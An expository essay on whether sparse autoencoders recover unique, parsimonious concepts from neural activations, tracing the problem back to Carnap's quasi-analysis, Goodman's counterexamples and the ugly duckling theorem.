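# Can sparse feature dictionaries recover unique, parsimonious concepts from neural activations?

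## What it would mean for a dictionary of concepts to be unique and parsimonious

A sparse feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states. Researchers fit the list so that each state is approximately a weighted sum of only a few directions. They often interpret each direction as one of the network's concepts, such as tennis or a decisive victory. Since 2023, the usual tool for learning these dictionaries has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained on the internal states of a larger one.

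Reading concepts off such a list assumes that the list is unique and minimal. If a second training run or a longer list gave different directions, we would need further argument to tell which of them were the network's own. A list full of compounds and duplicates would also misrepresent how many concepts there are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They doubt that SAEs find such a set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful, and much of the disagreement depends on what one requires of the list.

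### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A layer with d neurons maps each input to an activation vector of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious place to look for concepts. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

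The linear representation hypothesis puts the concepts in directions instead. It holds that the activation vector for an input x has the form

f(x) = Az(x)

where each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. Nearly all the entries of z(x) are zero. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", Peng and colleagues would expect non-zero entries for tennis, for each of the two players, for a championship match, for an event in England and for a lopsided win, and zeros for the great mass of things the headline has nothing to do with.

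If the hypothesis is right, adding two vectors should combine the contents they represent. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found that in an image network, the vector for a photograph of a dog plus the vector for a photograph of a cat came close to the vector for a photograph of both. Ten further examples gave the same result for the network's vectors but not for raw pixels. With so few examples, this is more of an illustration than a test.

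A language model presumably needs far more features than it has neurons in a layer. *Superposition* would allow this by having features share neurons, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the idea central to work on interpretability. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain it with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0). Because there are three features in only two dimensions, different colours can share a point. For example, a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) are both at (1/3, 0). If each colour can contain at most two of the three primaries, salmon is ruled out and no two colours share a point. The features are then recoverable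 because of sparsity, which is an assumption about the inputs and does not follow from the geometry alone.

The number of features that superposition can store depends on how they are decoded. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where features add up as directions, from linear accessibility, where each feature's value can be read off as a weighted sum of the neurons. If at most k of m features are active at once and any decoding procedure is allowed, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If the decoding must be linear, k² log m neurons are enough and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constants. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling k requires roughly twice the neurons under unrestricted decoding and nearly four times under linear decoding. Adding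 a threshold after the weighted sum does not reduce the linear requirement much. An SAE computes each feature's value with a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so it could in principle miss a feature that is present in the activation vector as a direction.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Write h for an activation vector. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the two steps are

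z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W gives one number for each unit of a wide layer, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The result z is the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each entry of z by the matching column of D and adds the columns up to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts all of these to make the following small:

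‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the code, multiplied by λ, which the experimenter chooses. The L1 penalty shrinks every weight towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred a TopK step, which keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero. With TopK, the penalty is no longer needed, and training minimises only the reconstruction error.

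SAEs can be very wide. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 units, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4. The simple encoder is appealing partly because it is fast. Bricken and colleagues also chose it because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot use.

Each unit of the wide layer, or latent, has an atom, which is its column of D, and an extension, which is the set of inputs on which it is active. To get a "concept", a researcher (or another language model) looks through inputs from the extension, writes a description that fits them, and attaches it to the atom. The training objective does not refer to concepts. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence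 of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some independent existence.

Even a perfect list of the concepts active in a system would leave out how the system combines them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

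### Two measures of parsimony

In the earlier example of the plane, now without green, suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and purple is (1, 1). A dictionary with only red and blue atoms needs both to represent purple, each with weight 1. If we add a third atom of length one in the direction of purple, (1, 1)/√2, that atom alone can represent purple, with weight √2.

| Dictionary | Number of atoms | Atoms used for red | Atoms used for blue | Atoms used for purple |
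|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), (1, 1)/√2 | 2 | 1 | out of reach | 1 |

Peng and colleagues call the number of atoms the *dictionary size* and the largest number of atoms used for any one input the *description length*. Adding the purple atom raises the size from 2 to 3 and cuts the description length from 2 to 1, so neither of the first two lists beats the other on both counts. The list in the last row achieves the lower value on both counts, but only if blue never appears by itself, because its atoms cannot produce (0, 1) with positive weights. Which list is most economical therefore depends on the data.

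The purple atom has another cost, which the table does not show. A reddish purple at (2, 1) is two parts red and one part blue. It is also one part red plus √2 of the purple atom. Both codes use two atoms and both are exact, so a single fixed dictionary now gives two answers about what is in the input. (The L1 penalty would pick the code with the purple atom, whose weights add up to 2.41 against 3. That is a fact about the penalty and hardly one about colour.)

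Leask and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. It could also have nine atoms, one for each combination, and use only one. Sparsity gives an SAE with room for nine atoms an incentive to learn the combinations, although they carry no information that the six atoms lack. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the choice would be between 200 atoms and 10,000.

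Varied data, by contrast, favor separate concepts. Peng and colleagues imagine someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk, and who coins one word, "sidewalktree", instead of using two. When a tree appears alone, the speaker needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, and would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start.

Short codes alone are not evidence that a dictionary has found structure in the data. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE using one latent per input could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no interesting structure. In the plane, 360 atoms, one for each degree, are enough to reconstruct any point from a single scaled atom with an error below one per cent of the point's length. The same 360 atoms would work for any data in the plane.

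The two measures therefore need to be weighted against each other, and the ordinary SAE objective doesn't do this. It penalizes the code but not the size of the dictionary, which the experimenter fixes beforehand, so an extra atom cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) keeps the L1 penalty and adds a second one, the sum over all atoms of the largest weight each receives on any input. An atom that no input uses adds nothing to this sum. In the colour example, with the two penalties weighted equally and with one red point, one blue point and n purple ones, the total penalty is 4 + 2n for the two-atom dictionary and about 5.41 + 1.41n for the three-atom one. The two-atom dictionary has the lower total with up to two purple points, and the three-atom dictionary does with three or more, so whether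 purple gets its own atom depends here only on how often it occurs.

Another approach is to measure parsimony in bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) computes a total description length that depends on both the number of active atoms and the size of the dictionary, since naming an atom takes more bits when the dictionary is longer. For GPT-2, a small language model, an SAE's code took 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for writing out all 768 activation values and 13,993 for a dictionary with a separate atom for every possible token sequence. This is a decent argument against both extremes, but it doesn't settle whether two dictionaries with quite different content could take the same number of bits.

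### Three things "recovery" can mean

The claim that an SAE has recovered a network's concepts may mean that independent runs produce matching atoms, that the atoms match features the network really has, or that they match human concepts. Each claim needs different evidence.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses the term statistical identifiability for agreement between runs, meaning that any two models that minimise the training loss give the same representation, up to some simple transformation and a small error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adapts this to SAEs by requiring two independently trained SAEs to have nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, after reordering the atoms and flipping signs where necessary. The reddish purple example shows why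 the codes must be compared as well as the atoms.

A match with the network's features is a case of structural identifiability, in which every run recovers the correct representation. This is a stronger property than agreement between runs, because if every run lands within a distance ε of the truth, any two runs lie within 2ε of each other. Runs that differ by more than 2ε therefore cannot all be that close to the truth. One of them still might be, by luck, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

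Agreement between runs does not guarantee that they have found the underlying concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns the same answer every time on the same data, but Peng and colleagues observe that its directions depend heavily on the dataset. Similarly, if red and blue always occur together in equal parts, every run will find the compound purple instead of the two separate colors.

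Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should nevertheless get training runs to agree first and worry about atomicity and completeness later. They built artificial data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents from five random starts. Agreement between runs rose and levelled off together with recovery of the true directions. This is encouraging, but the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and, in the TopK version, the correct k, neither of which anyone knows for a language model. A large part of the appeal of agreement between runs is that researchers can measure it in a real network, where they don't have the true features for comparison.

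Whether a dictionary's atoms match human concepts is a separate question from whether the dictionary is unique or parsimonious. A network may represent features for which nobody has a word, and an atom that is easy to label may not reappear in the next training run. Klindt and colleagues treat interpretability scores as proxies, used because the true features are unknown. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict the answers in 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and conceded that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A label can also score well without being accurate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" that scored well under the description "stop", because the scoring method gave too little weight to all the other places where "stop" occurs and the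 feature is inactive.

All three claims rest on the fact that activation vectors have no labels, so a method for finding concepts in them has little to go on except which vectors resemble each other. Philosophers tried to derive concepts from resemblance alone long before there were neural networks to study. Rudolf Carnap did so most thoroughly in the 1920s, using a procedure he called quasi-analysis. They also had to ask whether the resemblances determine a single set of concepts, and whether that set is free of compounds and duplicates.

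## Constructing properties from similarity: Carnap's method and Goodman's counterexamples (from 1922)

Carnap distinguished two ways of describing a set of items. We can list the characteristics or components of each item by itself, as a chemist lists the elements in a substance. Or we can give only the relations between the items, as a family tree does for a group of people. The second way mentions nothing outside the set, which Carnap counted as an advantage, but it is clumsy because every statement about one item brings in others. He designed quasi-analysis to turn a description of the second kind into one of the first. The input is a list of which items are similar to which. The output gives each item a set of "quasi-components", so that we can describe it on its own. They are only *quasi*-components because each is a class of items, not a part found by taking an item apart.

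Carnap worked out the method in a 1922 manuscript, which appeared in English as *Quasi-analysis* (Carnap, 2022). He used it in his 1928 book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World), usually called the *Aufbau*. The 1922 version is stricter, and some of the dispute over the method is due to that difference.

### Twelve sounds

The similarity relation has to be reflexive (every item is similar to itself) and symmetric (if a is similar to b, then b is similar to a). It must not be transitive: a can be similar to b, and b to c, while a and c have nothing to do with each other. Carnap sets four requirements for assigning quasi-components:

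1. Two similar items share at least one.
2. Two items that are not similar share none.
3. Two items that are similar to exactly the same items have exactly the same quasi-components.
4. No quasi-component is superfluous, in the sense that we could remove it and still satisfy the first three requirements.

His example is a set of twelve sounds: the single tones c, d and g; the two-tone chords c-e, f-a, d-f, c-f, d-a and c-g; and the three-tone chords d-f-a, c-e-g and c-e-a. Two sounds are similar if they share a tone. The method is given only the list of similar pairs, not the tones.

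The first step is to find the similarity circles. A similarity circle is a set of items that are all similar to one another, with no item outside the set similar to all of them. The twelve sounds form seven circles. Five of them each consist of all the sounds containing a particular tone (c, d, f, a or g). The sixth consists of f-a, c-f, c-e-a and d-f-a, and the seventh of f-a, d-f, d-a and d-f-a. In both the sixth and the seventh, any two sounds have a tone in common, but no tone occurs in all four.

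The fourth requirement removes the two odd circles. A circle is indispensable if it contains a pair of similar items that no other circle contains. The d circle, for instance, is indispensable because only it contains the pair d and d-f-a. But every pair in the two odd circles also occurs in one of the other five. Those five remain as Carnap's quasi-components, and they match five of the six tones.

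The missing tone is e. It occurs in three of the sounds, all of which also contain c. These three do not form a circle by themselves, because the single tone c is similar to each of them and so belongs in the same circle. The method therefore cannot distinguish c-e from c, or c-e-g from c-g. Carnap called e a "companion" of c and proved that no assignment meeting the four requirements contains a companion.

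Only one assignment meets the requirements for the twelve sounds. Carnap proved that there is only one whenever the indispensable circles together cover all the similar pairs. Otherwise there can be several, and an ordinary die shows how different they can be. Suppose the items are the six faces, and two faces are similar if they touch, so that each face is similar to every other except the one opposite. The similarity circles are then the eight corners, each a set of three faces. Every touching pair belongs to two corners, so no circle is indispensable. The corners {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6} cover every touching pair once. The remaining four, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, do too. Both lists meet all four requirements, no shorter list would, and the two have no quasi-component in common.

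In such cases, Carnap advises taking the list with the fewest members. If there is a tie, he says "the choice is of no consequence", unless reasons from outside the method decide it. This is reasonable for putting a set in order, but less so for finding out whether faces 1, 2 and 3 really have something in common that faces 1, 2 and 4 lack.

### From whole experiences to colours

In the *Aufbau*, Carnap wanted to show that all the concepts of science could be defined, step by step, from one relation between a single person's experiences. The relation holds between elementary experiences, each of which is everything the person sees, hears, smells and feels at one moment. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap’s Aufbau?*, traces the choice to start from whole experiences to the Gestalt theories of perception of the time. Carnap needed to construct qualities such as colours and smells from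 these unanalysed wholes before he could say anything about physical things.

The basic relation is recollected similarity. It holds between an earlier experience x and a later one y if the person compares a memory of x with y and finds them similar in some respect. For example, she might have seen a light red patch at the upper left of her visual field and now see a dark red one slightly lower. Carnap then ignores which experience came first and counts every experience as similar to itself. The result is part similarity, which is reflexive and symmetric, as the method requires.

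Carnap next forms similarity circles from part similarity. Because near matches count as part-similar, a circle does not yet stand for a single quality. Leitgeb explains this with a space for each sense, whose points are exact qualities, such as a certain shade at a certain place. Two experiences are part-similar if they contain qualities within some fixed distance of each other in one of these spaces. A circle should then correspond to a small ball in the space, such as all the shades close to a given red at places close to a given spot.

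Carnap gets from balls to points by intersecting circles. The smallest regions he reaches this way are the quality classes, and each is supposed to be the set of experiences that contain one exact quality. But an experience contains many qualities at once. If the person once saw a certain red while hearing a certain whistle, that experience belongs to a circle for the red and a circle for the whistle, so the two circles intersect although the qualities are not neighbours. Carnap called this accidental intersection, and his remedy was to ignore an overlap that is too small in proportion to the intersection already reached. Leitgeb reports that Goodman and others showed that some accidental intersections survive this remedy.

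Finally, Carnap defines a similarity relation between quality classes. A chain of neighbouring shades and places connects any two colours, and tones are connected in the same way, but presumably no such chain leads from a colour to a tone. Each connected group of quality classes is a sense class. Carnap identifies vision as the sense class with five dimensions: two for place in the visual field, and three for hue, brightness and saturation.

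Goodman found a separate fault in this last step. Carnap assumes that a person has finitely many experiences, so there are only finitely many quality classes. On the topological definition of dimension that Carnap used, every finite space has dimension zero, so dimension cannot distinguish vision from the other senses.

### When similarity circles give the wrong classes

The *Aufbau* keeps only the first two of the four requirements, as Thomas Mormann points out in *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*. If we ignore near matches, two items are similar if and only if they share a property, and the core of the method is to return all the similarity circles. Three items and the properties r, g and b can show both how the method works and how it fails.

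| Properties of items 1, 2 and 3 | Similar pairs | Classes returned | True extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r}, {r, g}, {g} | 1–2, 2–3 | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | r: {1, 2}; g: {2, 3} |
| {r, g}, {g, b}, {r, b} | all three | {1, 2, 3} | r: {1, 3}; g: {1, 2}; b: {2, 3} |
| {r, b}, {r}, {r, b} | all three | {1, 2, 3} | r: {1, 2, 3}; b: {1, 3} |

In the first row, the method returns exactly the extensions of r and g.

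The second row shows what Nelson Goodman called an imperfect community. Items 1 and 2 are similar because they share g, 2 and 3 because they share b, and 1 and 3 because they share r. The method puts all three into one class, although no property is common to all three, and it finds none of the real properties.

The third row shows the companionship difficulty. Property b occurs only together with r, so item 2, which has r alone, is similar to both items that have b. The method therefore returns the set of items that have r, but never the set of items that have b. It missed the tone e for the same reason.

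With more items, the method can find all the real properties and still add a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Goodman gives an example with six bars: one black, one red, one green, one green and black, one black and red, and one with all three colours. Here the circles are exactly the three colour classes. Now suppose the last bar loses its black part. The green-black, black-red and green-red bars are still similar to one another, but they no longer have a colour common to all three. The method returns the three colour classes plus a fourth class of these three bars.

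Carnap's fourth requirement would have removed that class, because the three colour circles already cover all its pairs. The stricter method of 1922 always succeeds if each property occurs alone in one item and also occurs in at least one other. An item that has only r is similar just to the items that have r, so the extension of r is the only circle that contains it and is therefore indispensable. Since any two similar items share some property, these extensions cover all the similar pairs, and the fourth requirement removes any other circle. The condition is not necessary, because among the twelve sounds f and a never occur alone, and the method still finds them.

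Without the fourth requirement, the method can fail even when the data include every combination of colours. Suppose there are three colours and one item for each of their seven combinations. The three two-coloured items and the three-coloured one are all similar to one another, and they form a fourth circle that corresponds to no colour. With four colours and all fifteen combinations, eight of the twelve circles are false.

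The fourth requirement cannot help with the last two rows of the table, where there is only one circle to begin with.

### Carnap's defence and Goodman's alternative

Carnap knew that similarity could mislead in these ways, but he thought this would happen only in exceptional circumstances. Pincock (2009), in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*, reads him as replying that a person in such circumstances could not notice that anything was wrong. Since the system is supposed to reconstruct her knowledge, the gap would be in what she knows rather than in the definitions.

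This answer works quite well for companionship. Someone who has never experienced b without r, and who has only similarities to go on, has no grounds for separating them. The answer is weaker for the imperfect community, where the definitions add a quality that none of her experiences contains. On an ordinary view of experience, she could probably tell that no quality was common to all three moments, even if a list of similar pairs cannot show it.

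The claim that failures are exceptional has not held up well either. Leitgeb examined the method formally in 2007 and reports that a person's experiences are "extremely likely" to lead to classes significantly different from the intended ones. He adds that the problem remains even when the experiences are as varied as the spaces of qualities allow. The example of the seven colour combinations shows how that can happen.

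In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Goodman objected that the definitions in such a system must not rest on "doubtful extrasystematic assumptions". Carnap's definitions pick out the right classes only if the experiences happen to be related in a favourable way. But we can say what "favourable" means only by talking about the qualities in the experiences, which the definitions were supposed to introduce. The objection does not depend on how often the definitions fail.

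Goodman therefore started from qualities and had to build concrete experiences out of them, the reverse of Carnap's task. His basic elements are qualia, such as phenomenal colours, places in the visual field, and times, and his basic relation is *togetherness*. A spot of colour at a moment is the mereological sum of a colour, a place and a time that are together, meaning the whole that has these three as its parts. Further definitions place the qualia of each kind on a map, with similar qualia near each other.

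According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, companionship cannot arise in Goodman's system, because no two concrete items have all their qualities in common. Three qualia might still be together in pairs without all being together, which would be a new kind of imperfect community. Goodman can exclude this case because togetherness also applies to sums of qualia, so he can check whether the sum of a colour and a place is together with a time. His system avoids Carnap's difficulties, but it takes qualities as given, so it leaves open whether anyone can derive qualities from similarity.

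### Did Goodman read Carnap fairly?

Cohnitz, in *The Unity of Goodman’s Thought*, shows that Goodman did not read Carnap as trying to ground knowledge with certainty in immediate experience. Historians have often assumed that Carnap had this aim, and have presented Goodman's system as a rival to his on that basis. In his 1941 doctoral thesis, Goodman wrote that Carnap's elements "simply constitute one possible starting point" and that whether they really come first in knowledge is beside the point. Goodman's objections to quasi-analysis are therefore technical, and a defence of Carnap's philosophical aims does not answer them. In his later replies, Carnap seems to concede the objections, although Pincock notes that scholars disagree about whether he had changed his mind or was being polite.

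Mormann also gives a technical defence in *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*. He complains that Goodman and almost everyone after him discussed only the first two requirements, and says that many of the supposed counterexamples violate the third. The imperfect community of three items does violate it. Each item is similar to all three, so the third requirement gives them all the same quasi-components and rules out the assignment {r, g}, {g, b} and {r, b}. Carnap used this same pattern in 1922 to show that the third requirement does not follow from the other three. The companionship case in the table also violates the third requirement. On this view, Goodman faulted the method for not producing assignments that its own rules exclude.

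This defence has two problems. First, Goodman was criticising the *Aufbau*, which by Mormann's own account does not contain the third requirement. Second, and more importantly, the requirement changes what counts as a correct answer without helping anyone find r, g and b. If those are the properties the three items really have, a method that obeys the requirement will still miss them.

Mormann gave a broader reply to Goodman in *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis* (1994). He treats quasi-analysis as a special case of a general theory of structural representation, similar to the theory of measurement. In measurement, we assign numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things, and more than one scale can do this. Likewise, a quasi-analysis assigns sets of quasi-components to things so that two things share a component exactly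 when they are similar. Mormann accepts that even a finite set of items can have several minimal analyses. If we delete superfluous components one at a time, the result depends on the order in which we delete them. Mormann does not share the view of Goodman and many others that this lack of uniqueness is fatal.

The comparison with measurement is only partly apt. A formula converts Celsius readings into Fahrenheit, and both scales agree about which of two days was warmer, whereas the two analyses of the die disagree about which faces belong together. That disagreement may not matter to someone who wants a compact representation of the similarities, but Goodman's objection still stands if the goal is to recover the properties that produced the similarities.

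Toader (2004), in *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, rejects both Goodman's and Mormann's interpretations. He thinks the debate has neglected the concept of a local sign, which in older theories of perception is a mark within a sensation that indicates its place in the visual field. He uses this concept to reconstruct the method with diagrams and describes a system for constructing qualities in continuous domains.

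### When the method works, and why no method always works

Similarity circles give the right answer exactly when the result is adequate, meaning both faithful and full. The result is *faithful* if every class that the method returns is the extension of a real property, and *full* if the method returns the extension of every real property.

The result is faithful if and only if every set of mutually similar items has a property common to all its members. For finitely many items, it is enough to check the properties three at a time. For any three properties, not necessarily different, some property must cover all the items that have at least two of them. Suppose this condition holds but some set of mutually similar items has no common property, and consider the smallest such set. It has at least three members. Leaving out each of three members in turn gives three smaller sets, each of which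 has a common property. Every member of the original set has at least two of these three properties, so by the condition some property covers the whole set, which is a contradiction. The imperfect community fails the condition because all three items have two of r, g and b, but no property covers all three.

The result is full if and only if, for each property, every item that lacks it is dissimilar to at least one item that has it. Companionship and imperfect community both break this condition. In the imperfect community example, item 2 lacks r but is similar to both items that have it, because it shares g with one and b with the other. This is why r is missing from the second row of the table, even though r is not a companion of any other property. If the result is faithful, only companionship can stop it from being full, because any extension the method misses lies inside a larger circle,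 and in a faithful result that circle is the extension of another property.

Both conditions concern the real properties, so nobody can check them from the similarities alone. Suppose that three items share one property p and have no others. Each is similar to each, exactly as in the imperfect community. No rule that works only from similarity can get both cases right, because it receives the same input and must give the same output. If it returns one property common to all three items, it is wrong about the imperfect community, and if it returns three properties, each common to two items, it is wrong about p.

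Three items form seven non-empty sets, each a possible extension of a property, so there are 128 possible lists of properties. All three items are similar to one another in 72 of these lists, and Carnap's method gives the same single class for all 72.

The same problem arises for relations between more than two items. Suppose we know, for any three items, whether they share a property. Now take four items. In one case they all have p. In another there are four properties, and each item lacks a different one. Any three items share a property in both cases, so the relation is the same. For a relation between n items, the same construction works with n + 1 items.

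In 1975 Rolf Eberle suggested a more discriminating relation: x is similar to y in a respect in which z is similar to neither. This separates the imperfect community from the case of p, since items 1 and 2 share g, which item 3 lacks. But neither this nor any other three-place relation can separate all cases. Ten items have 1,023 possible extensions, so there are 2^1023 possible lists of properties. A three-place relation either holds or fails for each of the 1,000 ordered triples, so there are only 2^1000 such relations, and some different lists must give the same one. The same is true for any fixed number of places once there are enough items, because 2^N eventually exceeds any fixed power of N.

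Leitgeb draws the general conclusion that no similarity relation between a fixed, finite number of experiences can carry all the information in a set of properties. No method can therefore succeed in every possible case, but a method can still succeed when some assumption about the properties holds, such as that each sometimes occurs alone.

### Changing what is given

Leitgeb describes two earlier responses to Goodman's counterexamples. David Lewis (1983) allowed the similarity relation to be contrastive and to take any number of items at once. We can then say that the members of a group resemble one another in a way that nothing outside the group does. We can always recover properties from this relation, but using it comes close to simply listing their extensions. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra (2002) used numerical degrees of similarity and applied them to more than the original items.

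Leitgeb thinks that Carnap's basic relation is too weak in three ways. Two whole experiences count as similar if they share just one red spot, there is no way to tell whether two pairs of experiences are similar in the same respect, and similarity has no degrees. Leitgeb's own solution is to replace whole experiences with *tropes*, which are particular instances of properties, such as the range of reds at the upper left of someone's visual field over the last few moments. Each trope corresponds to an interval of time and to a convex region in the space of one sense. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points.

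Apart from set membership, there are two basic relations. One trope can be wholly before another, and a set of tropes can overlap in quality, which means that their regions all share a point.

This works because intervals are convex. If every two of several stretches of time overlap, the latest beginning comes no later than the earliest end, so some moment belongs to all of them. An imperfect community of intervals is therefore impossible, and Leitgeb can safely define a moment in Carnap's way, as a largest set of tropes that all overlap in time with one another.

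In a plane, checking pairs is no longer enough. Three discs can each overlap the other two without all three sharing a point, which is the imperfect community again. But if every three regions in a finite collection of convex regions in a plane share a point, then there is a point common to all of them. Helly's theorem generalises this to n dimensions, where it is enough to check the regions n + 1 at a time. For the five-dimensional space of vision, that means six at a time.

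Leitgeb first uses the theorem to define the dimension of a sense as the number k for which checking k + 1 tropes at a time is always enough and checking k is not. This definition works for finitely many tropes, so he can identify vision by its five dimensions after all. He uses the theorem again to define a quality point as a largest set of tropes that all overlap in quality. Accidental intersections do not occur because a trope has only one region in one sense, unlike a whole experience, which has many qualities.

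The overlap relation applies to sets of any size, but Leitgeb notes that a relation between seven tropes could replace it. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which shows that no relation between a fixed finite number of tropes is enough for arbitrary properties. Leitgeb assumes that properties are convex regions, which excludes the arrangements that make such relations fail. He also has to assume that the tropes are varied enough, and spread evenly enough over each space, for chains of overlap to link the tropes within each sense.

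His assumption of convexity has some independent support. He takes it from Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions, and he adds that if two qualities are similar in a certain respect, anything between them should be similar to both in that respect.

The solution gives up similarity between unanalysed wholes as its starting point. It starts instead from tropes, each of which already belongs to one sense and has a definite range of quality, and from temporal order and overlap, which are not relations of similarity. Leitgeb defines similarity later, from overlap. He also has to construct the whole experience of a moment, which Carnap started from, as the set of tropes that occur at that moment.

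## Objections to defining any concept by similarity (from 1969)

In his counterexamples to Carnap, Goodman took a list of similar pairs as given and examined what a method could do with it. Around 1970, he, Satosi Watanabe and W. V. Quine questioned whether there is such a list to start from. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so someone must choose which ways count before asking which pairs are similar. If that choice already requires concepts, concepts cannot come from similarity.

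### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Watanabe published a theorem that he named after Andersen's story of the ugly duckling. Suppose there are n objects and every set of them is the extension of some property. Each object is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2^n properties. Any two objects share the properties whose sets contain both. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of such a set, so every pair of objects shares 2^(n−2) properties.

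If each subset of three swans a, b and c and one duckling u counts as a property, there are 16 properties. Swans a and b share {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, u} and {a, b, c, u}. Swan a and the duckling share {a, u}, {a, b, u}, {a, c, u} and {a, b, c, u}. Every pair shares four properties, so on this count no pair is more alike than another. Goodman gives the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), except that he leaves out the empty set and so has 2^n − 1 properties.

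The set {a, u} may look too arbitrary to be a property. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives a version of the proof that starts from predicates instead, and allows any others built from them with "and", "or" and "not". If things are white or dark, and small or large, there are four complete descriptions. Every predicate is equivalent to a list of the descriptions it allows, so there are again 16 predicates. A small white thing and a large white thing share four of them: "white", "white or small", "white or large", and the predicate that is true of everything. A small white thing and a large dark thing also share four: "white or large", "dark or small", the predicate that is true of everything, and "small and white, or large and dark", which we can call "matched".

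Logic alone gives no reason to count only "white" and "small" and exclude "matched" as an artificial compound. If we start from "white" and "matched", then "small" is the compound, since a thing is small if it is both white and matched or neither. The table counts the yes-or-no questions on which two things agree.

| Pair | "White?" and "small?" | "White?" and "matched?" | All 16 predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
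| Small white, large white | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Small white, small dark | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Small white, large dark | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The small white thing is more like the small dark one than like the large dark one according to the first pair of questions, but the reverse is true according to the second pair.

The theorem establishes that degrees of similarity require a prior selection or weighting of properties, which counting cannot supply. It does not prove that a swan and a duckling really are as alike as two swans. As Blumson points out, that conclusion needs two further premises: that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and that the degree of resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. Under these premises, if we measure resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two things has, any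 two different things resemble each other to degree 1/3. Nobody believes this, so we must reject at least one premise. Four birds are enough to produce the problem, though philosophers have often blamed it on there being infinitely many properties.

### Selecting and weighting properties

David Lewis (1983) proposed that the world determines which properties count towards similarity. On his view, a few properties are *natural*, and things that share them really resemble each other, while the rest correspond to arbitrary sets. Lewis looked to physics for the basic natural properties, such as mass and charge. This gives a non-arbitrary list, but two birds, or two colours, do not usually resemble each other in mass or charge. To account for everyday similarity, Lewis has to assume that less basic properties are also natural to some degree, and that these degrees do not depend on our interests.

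Finding a rule for selecting properties is hard, and Blumson tries several. If we keep only the properties that something actually has, every pair still has a similarity of 1/3, because the rule removes none of the properties that either member has. If we keep only complete descriptions, any two different things share none, so every pair has a similarity of 0.

David Armstrong, an influential defender of sparse properties, allowed conjunctions of properties that occur together but no disjunctions or negations. John Bacon found a flaw in this rule in 1986. Suppose an object has two properties, a and b. By Armstrong's rule, "a and b" is also a property. But a is logically equivalent to "a, or both a and b", a disjunction that the rule forbids unless its two parts are the same property. So a must be the same property as "a and b". The same reasoning applies to b, which makes a and b the same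 property. Each object therefore has only one property, and different objects again have nothing in common.

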